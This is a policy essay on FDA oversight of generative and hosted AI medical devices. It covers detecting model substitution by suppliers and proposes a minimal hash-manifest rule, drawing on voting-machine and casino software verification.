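Other devices use *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to particular tasks. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) found only two 510(k) summaries containing the term as of 1 May 2026. Both were for Aidoc tools that flag urgent findings on CT scans. Aidoc has its own foundation model, so these tools probably depend less on an outside supplier.

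Innolitics lists 12 more devices on weaker evidence, some of it very weak. The list includes Annalise Enterprise because its parent company has launched a foundation model, although the FDA describes the product's model as a convolutional neural network. Innolitics thinks companies prefer familiar terms because they make a product look more like its predicate. If so, the public record can't show how many devices rely on another company's model.

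### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. On the paper's web page, the agency states that it isn't proposing policy changes or telling companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

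The FDA distinguishes three sources of change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026):

- the device maker updates or retrains the software
- the model itself keeps evolving
- the developer of a third-party model updates it

The FDA is considering letting device makers handle some changes just by documenting them in their quality systems, while requiring its authorisation first for others. A predetermined change control plan could cover changes the maker can anticipate. In Question 22 of its discussion paper, the FDA asks which changes makers can handle within the quality system alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

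In Question 24, the FDA asks how device makers should detect third-party updates and judge whether they affect safety or effectiveness. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

These updates fit existing law badly. The 510(k) rule applies to a company that is about to change its device, but here another company may already have changed it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a similar gap in the quality system rule. A design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative device may change continuously or lose accuracy without a design change.

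The FDA's main idea for checking a changed device is to repeat the tests it passed before sale. The company would first run a set of *benchmarks* (standard tests) on the finished product, as patients or clinicians will use it. The paper suggests ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, calculating doses and giving consistent answers on repeated runs. After a change, the company would run the same benchmarks and compare the results with the original pass marks. It could also repeat them on a schedule, which might catch a supplier's unannounced update. The FDA also suggests having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations.

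Repeating a benchmark after an update is less reliable when another company hosts the model. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and a device maker usually can't see what its supplier trained on. If the product scores better after an update, the new model may have been trained on the questions. Private test sets reduce this risk, though the device maker still has to send the questions to the supplier's servers.

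The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which proposed this in 2024 and sells development services to device companies, strongly supports the idea because it would lower the cost of reaching the market. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The trade seems more reasonable for software that records glucose values, which a clinician can check within minutes, than for software that detects cancer, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

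Covington expects that formal rules could take several months or years. The FDA took about five years after its 2019 discussion paper to finish its earlier guidance on change plans for AI devices.

### Master files for foundation models

The paper also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to that file in its own submission without needing to see its contents.

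According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, its safeguards and whether audit logs are available. The developer could also include "update notification commitments", which matter most for version drift because they could give device makers time to test a new model before it reaches patients.

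Filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A large supplier may earn little from medical devices and so have little reason to accept obligations for them. Advance notice wouldn't by itself keep the old version available. A device maker given 30 days' warning couldn't solve the problem in time if its product needed four months of review.

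### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. It is less clear which company is best equipped when one makes the device and another hosts the model. The device maker can test the finished product, but only the host knows exactly what it changed in the model.

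*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telehealth group ATA Action called for manufacturer accountability and supported change control plans. A plan could help when a supplier retires a model if it named the kind of replacement the device maker might use and the tests the replacement had to pass. But it couldn't authorise an update in advance if the supplier released the update before the device maker had run those tests.

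The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include both device makers and suppliers of foundation models, objected to testing a device's general "competency". It wants tests of the specific tasks the device performs. That criticism seems right for supplier updates, because a newer model may answer medical questions better and still be worse at recording a number from a patient's message.

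Other regulators are still working on their approach. US and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Under Japan's system, manufacturers notify the regulator before each planned change, which can work for a hosted model only if the supplier tells the manufacturer about the change first.

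### Testing a hosted model from outside

A device maker that can't inspect the weights can still test the model's answers. The simplest method is to save the approved version's answers to a fixed set of prompts, then send the same prompts again at regular intervals. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether doing this every night would be enough to catch a supplier's unannounced change. With nightly testing, a changed model could serve patients for up to a day before the next test.

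A complete replacement should be easy to detect with fixed prompts, at least if the new model behaves as differently as the one in Ku and Siddiqui's comparison. In 50 cases, the replacement changed 19 decisions, while ordinary variation would change less than one on average. Partial rerouting is harder to detect because if the supplier sent only 10% of requests to the replacement, about two decisions in 50 would change, which could happen by chance.

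More sensitive tests use the full text of each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one for testers who have a copy of the genuine model. For each prompt, the tester generates many answers with that copy and finds where the supplier's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest if the supplier is running the same model, whereas they tend to cluster if it is running a different one. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest supplier can't recognise them and send only those to the genuine model.

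A very sensitive test may also flag honest suppliers, because they run the same model on different hardware and with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by first adjusting for *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. It then counts the answers that would still be very unusual for the genuine model, and compares that count with results from a range of legitimate set-ups.

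The method detected substitution of 10% of requests after a few hundred requests, which cost cents and took a few minutes of GPU time. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services in the main test, which covered two model families. Because the sample was small, the method could still exceed that limit on as many as about 11% of honest services.

A tester needs many more requests to detect rarer substitution. If 10% of requests go to a substitute model, a tester who sends 29 requests has a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, but one odd answer proves little. At 1%, the tester needs 299 requests just to have the same chance.

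*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes several ways a supplier can hide a model substitution. It can mix answers from two models, recognise test prompts or limit the information it returns with each answer. It can also run a quantised copy of the original model, which may give very similar answers. A supplier may do this without intending to deceive, since quantisation is a common way to save money.

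The more serious obstacle for many device makers is that both statistical tests compare the supplier's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model, which the tester runs itself. This is possible when the weights can be downloaded, but a company that uses a closed model has only the answers it saved. It has to collect enough of them before the supplier retires the approved version.

Detecting a change also doesn't show whether it matters to patients, so the device maker needs to test the model on the medical task. Suppose the approved version records the wrong glucose value in 1% of messages. The device maker tests the current model on 200 messages with known values and raises an alarm at six or more errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, fewer than 2% of tests will raise a false alarm. The test will detect a rise to 4% about 81% of the time, but a rise to 2% only about 21% of the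 time.

The company would need roughly 800 messages to detect that doubling 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Messages are much easier to collect than confirmed strokes or cancers, because staff can compare each recorded value with the message itself.

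## Which gaps cryptographic identity would close

The maker of a device built on a hosted model cannot hash the weights because it does not have them. But most AI devices on the FDA's list are imaging tools, whose makers usually hold the weights, so a cryptographic check is at least possible. The table below shows how such a check would handle nine faults, assuming that the manifest covers the weights, preprocessing, runtime library and clinical settings, and that the hospital's server checks its installed copy against the manifest at every start.

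| Fault | Would the check detect it? | Who would have to run it? | Does a duty already cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong version installed | Yes | The hospital, or the product itself | Only at installation, when the manufacturer must check |
| Setting changed at one site | Yes, if the manifest lists the setting | The hospital, or the product itself | No general US duty to recheck |
| Tampering | Yes, unless the attacker also controls the check | Somebody outside the affected server | Partly; makers of connected devices must show reasonable security |
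| Unreviewed change by the manufacturer | Only against a manifest that the regulator holds | The hospital or the regulator | Yes, but the manufacturer decides whether a change needs review |
| Hosted model replaced | No, unless the host supplies proof | The hosting company | Partly, through supplier agreements |
| Incident report without a version | No, but a hash stored with each result would identify the version | Whoever writes the report | Partly; the manufacturer must give identifiers it can reasonably find |
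| Data drift | No | Monitoring needs confirmed diagnoses instead | In the EU; no general duty in the US |
| Harmful but authorised update | No | Only accuracy tests or monitoring can find it | Yes, through change-plan tests and recalls |
| Flaw present at approval | No | Only accuracy tests or monitoring can find it | Yes, through the original review and recalls |

The check is most useful for detecting wrong versions, which can otherwise go unnoticed for years. Comparing hashes would expose an old weights file at the next restart. The manifest also has to specify the hardware. In Baxter's mix-up, genuine software ran on the wrong generation of pump, which checking against a list of permitted files would not have detected.

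It is easy to detect that a setting has changed, but harder to judge whether the change is a good one. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes BEACON, a model that warns intensive-care staff in Bern of circulatory and respiratory failure. The hospital stopped sending physicians the alarms from the first hour after admission, which made up 16.5% of the total, because doctors are already paying close attention then. If BEACON had had an approved manifest that covered its alert rules, this sensible change would have set off a warning.

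European rules for measuring instruments, such as electricity meters, suggest a way to handle settings like thresholds. WELMEC (2026), an association of measurement authorities, distinguishes "type-specific" parameters, which belong to the type of instrument and count as part of its software, from "device-specific" ones, which depend on the individual instrument. In a stroke tool, a threshold fixed by the manufacturer would be type-specific, and its hash would have to match the approved one. If hospitals may choose the threshold, the manifest could list the permitted values and the server could log each change. Checking against this list could also reveal that a tuberculosis programme had installed version 7 of CAD4TB but kept the threshold for version 6, if the manufacturer specified different values for the two versions.

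The check adds less to existing policy on tampering. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, final guidance from February 2026, already recommends controls for the integrity of code, data and execution. Against a skilled attacker, the hospital would need remote attestation or an on-site inspector. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that aren't ready yet.

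Matching hashes are no evidence against data drift, a harmful update or a flaw present from the start. At most, the hashes would show which hospitals run a release that has turned out to be faulty.

### When the manufacturer signs its own change

Suppose a company retrains its stroke model, wrongly decides that a letter to file is enough, signs a new manifest and updates the software at every hospital. The installed files match the manifest, the signature is valid, and each server's chip confirms that the server loaded those files. Every check passes, although the FDA has never reviewed the change.

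Some published designs have this gap. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes that a chip sign a certificate for each output, containing the time, the hardware's identifier and hashes of the question, the answer and the weight manifest. An auditor would verify the chip's certificate, its signature, the system software, the manifest and the answer. But the auditor would compare the manifest with one published by the model's vendor, so the vendor could pass all five checks with an unreviewed update by publishing a new manifest for it. VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* describes voting machines that display a signed hash of their software as a QR code. A website checks the machine's certificate against VotingWorks' own root certificate. Passing this check is good evidence against tampering by outsiders, but not against an unauthorised change by VotingWorks.

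Diagnos supplied an uncleared version of its retinal software, CARA. That version would presumably have passed a check against the company's own manifest, but it would have failed a check against an FDA-held list of cleared versions.

The regulator, or another party independent of the manufacturer, therefore has to hold the reference manifest. An examiner of voting equipment for the Texas Secretary of State likewise concluded that "The vendor should not supply the golden hashes" after finding reference hashes on the manufacturer's verification disc.

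A regulator's list also needs protection. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker who compromises the body certifying a model can get a swapped one certified. They propose checking the model's behavior as well, which a hospital could do by rerunning a few hundred stored scans.

### Hash checks on voting machines

For voting systems certified by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC), an independent laboratory makes the reference hashes. The manufacturer provides its source code, and the laboratory builds, installs and tests the software itself. According to the EAC, this lets election officials verify that their software matches the tested version. It also prevents a manufacturer from having one build tested and filing the hashes of another.

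Federal certification of voting systems is voluntary, and states may adopt all, some or none of the federal guidelines, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Overview of Testing and Certification In The United States* (2025). Texas requires counties to run hash checks on voting equipment when they receive it, and on a sample of each type before an election, as the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026) explains. The sample is ten devices or 5%, whichever is fewer, so a county with 60 ballot-marking devices has to check three. If six of the 60 had the wrong software, the sample would miss all six about 72% of the time. A hospital usually runs an AI tool on far fewer machines, so it could check them all.

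In September 2025, staff in Cochise County, Arizona, hashed the software on 35 election machines, including scanners and ballot-marking devices, while federal officials watched. All 35 matched, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026). But the county had volunteered, and the commission can conduct such reviews only by invitation or with permission, so the result is weak evidence of how common wrong versions are elsewhere.

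In *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, a report on an earlier voting-system examination in Texas, Mechler (2020) describes forgetting to copy the file of trusted hashes before running the manufacturer's verification script. The script still reported a match because it checked only for reported differences and ignored the error message about the missing file. The scripts for the manufacturer's other scanners and voting devices had the same bug.

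Mechler also learned that the manufacturer's staff had been running the checks for customers. For the computers that manage elections, the instructions told users to create their own reference hashes immediately after installation. With those hashes, users could detect later changes, but not whether the original installation was correct. A hospital would repeat the mistake if it hashed whatever the manufacturer's engineer had installed and treated that hash as the approved version's.

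### Hash checks in casinos

Nevada requires more frequent checks. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a slot machine must compare its programs, data and graphics with the approved components every time it starts or somebody opens its door. If the check fails, the machine locks until a person intervenes. A server that runs games must be able to check its programs at least every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days.

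Casinos can also check games themselves. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier* hashes a game file and looks up its approval status in a database, which the Board tries to update weekly. Casinos have a reason to use it, because under Nevada law (2020) anyone who operates an unapproved device, or one with an unapproved significant modification, faces disciplinary action. Hospitals have no comparable duty under US device law to check their AI software.

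Parts of the Nevada standard are out of date, even though the Board amended it in February 2026. On-demand checks still use SHA-1, although researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. The standard also permits 512-bit keys for protecting the server's hashes. If those are RSA keys, they are far shorter than the longest RSA number publicly factored. A medical rule should let the regulator replace such methods quickly.

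Wrong versions still reach casinos in places with similar rules. *Verification of Critical Game Software*, from Ontario's gaming regulator, AGCO, requires certain gaming systems to check their game software before startup, at regular intervals and on demand. Yet AGCO fined one operator C$120,000 for 40 instances of revoked or unapproved software at four casinos in February and March 2025. The software was in bill validators, which accept cash, so the automatic check may not have covered it. The case shows that an operator can install wrong versions at several sites within weeks. It isn't evidence of how well hash checks find wrong versions, because AGCO's announcement doesn't explain how the software was discovered.

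### A minimal rule for clinical AI

No regulator or standards body appears to have proposed or rejected a mandatory hash rule for clinical AI. Noori and colleagues designed a related system, MedLog, that creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. One of each record's nine fields identifies the model and version, which could include a hash but doesn't have to. Pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam produced about 3.1 million records, so attaching a version to every output seems practical.

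*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* calls for hospitals to keep an inventory of model versions and record which one contributed to each examination. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* would also trace the configuration and the environment in which the software runs. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a registry of manifests with change logs and a way to restore earlier versions. These records would help a hospital trace a result, but they wouldn't necessarily expose a change that the manufacturer should have submitted for review.

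A minimal rule could build on them with four requirements:

1. The manufacturer files a manifest of the exact build it tested with its submission.
2. The regulator publishes the manifest's hash in its device database, with a date and status.
3. The product stores that hash with every output.
4. Every incident report about the product includes the hash.

The manufacturer would also file a manifest for each later release before shipping it, and state whether the release is allowed under a new clearance, an authorised change plan, or the manufacturer's own decision that the change needs no review. The regulator would publish the new hash and the stated reason without reviewing the release. One entry in the US database can cover many releases, as Transpara's "2.Y.Z" entry does, so each entry would need a list of hashes.

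Unreviewed changes would then no longer go unnoticed. The hospital's check would fail if the company didn't file, and if it did, the database would show that the company had made the decision itself. Under this rule, the FDA would have received notice of iRhythm's algorithm change almost three years before the inspection that led to the company's warning letter, but it would still have needed staff to read the notice and ask questions.

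If the rule had applied to Rapid VO in July 2026, the database would list one hash, marked "reviewed". Suppose iSchemaView then retrains the model in March 2028 for a new make of scanner, and the new version passes the tests in its change plan. The company would file a second manifest with different weights, and the database would add its hash, marked "released under change plan, version 1".

If one hospital installs the update and another misses it, both servers still match an authorised manifest, the new one or the old one, so neither shows an error. The server with the older version can still warn that a newer release exists, which matters if that hospital buys one of the new scanners.

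In May, the updated software misses a blockage and the patient is seriously injured. The stored result contains the hash, so the incident report identifies the release even if it has no date, as was common in the reports that Babic and colleagues studied. An engineer can run the same scan through the old version to see whether it would have found the blockage. If further tests show that the update is worse, the FDA can mark its hash "withdrawn", and servers that check the database daily will raise an alert within a day. None of these steps proves that iSchemaView ran the tests in its plan properly, so an inspector still has to read the company's files.

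### Objections

A filing requirement could delay security patches. The security objectives in FDA guidance include protecting devices against unauthorised changes and being able to update them quickly, according to 24x7 Magazine. DLA Piper (2026) also notes that the agency advises designing devices for timely patches.

Voting equipment gives some support to this worry. Even a change that doesn't materially affect a certified system needs a laboratory's endorsement and the EAC's approval. The release that Mechler examined included Windows security updates "available at the time of certification testing", so later updates presumably had to wait for another approved change. The manufacturer called for keeping those systems off outside networks, which makes delay less dangerous, but many hospital systems need to be connected. The minimal rule avoids most of the delay because a company can file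 a manifest and ship the patch in the same hour. The database would have to update just as quickly, so Nevada's weekly schedule would be too slow.

Locking the software after a failed check could do more harm than a late patch. Locking a stroke tool could delay a patient's treatment, which is worse than the money a casino loses when a slot machine locks. The tool could instead keep running, mark its results "unverified" and alert an engineer. For software that sets drug doses, stopping may be safer. The manufacturer should decide in advance how the software will respond to a failed check and include that in the submission.

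False alarms are likely at first. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates, so hospitals would often need new reference hashes. Under the Texas guide, officials who find a mismatch should check that they have the right reference file and followed the right steps, or request a new copy if theirs may be corrupted. Radanliev and colleagues report that tools for making component lists can disagree, so regulators should try the rule at a few hospitals before making it compulsory.

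A false match is more dangerous than a false mismatch because nobody investigates a match. Before relying on the check, an engineer could alter one file in a test copy, then remove the reference manifest, and confirm that the check fails both times.

Trade secrets are a smaller problem. A hash of a large weights file doesn't reveal the weights, but a hash of a short settings file might reveal a secret threshold. If the file contains only a number from 0.00 to 1.00, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The regulator should keep the full manifest confidential and publish only a single hash of the whole document. Competitors would still learn how often the company releases updates, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for letting hospitals check them.

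The cost to small companies depends on how much independent testing the rule requires. Building an AI product from its source would require a laboratory to retrain the model, which can be expensive and may not produce identical weights. The laboratory could instead run the filed version on the company's test scans and confirm the reported results, but that would also cost money. The Nevada Gaming Control Board, for example, charges manufacturers for inspecting both gaming devices and modifications to games it has already approved. The minimal rule needs no laboratory, and a company that follows IEC 62304 already lists the parts of each release, so the company's main new costs would probably be adapting older products and helping hospitals investigate mismatches.

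But without a laboratory, the regulator has to trust that the company tested the build it filed. A sensible compromise would be for a laboratory to rerun the tests on a random sample of products and on any product whose later results look suspicious.

A harder objection to answer is that a green "verified" mark could reassure doctors about a tool that has become less accurate. The British Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV to pay £122,835 for running slots too fast* (2026) describes a comparable failure. Sixteen online games ran faster than the legal limit, some as far back as 2021, because the company had tested their speed with a manual stopwatch. Matching their files with the tested versions wouldn't have revealed the problem. A hospital's screen should therefore say "authorised version" and show separately when anyone last measured the tool's accuracy.

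Some systems already check both a program's files and its performance. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that records hashes of a medical-imaging model's weights along with its accuracy in different groups of patients. Nevada's gambling rules also require both checks for games that involve skill. A machine must verify its files, and every 10,000 games it must calculate its actual payout rate and compare it with the theoretical rate. If the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row, the machine has to stop. Checking performance takes longer in breast screening because the service has to wait for confirmed diagnoses, sometimes for years, while a gambling machine can count its payouts immediately.
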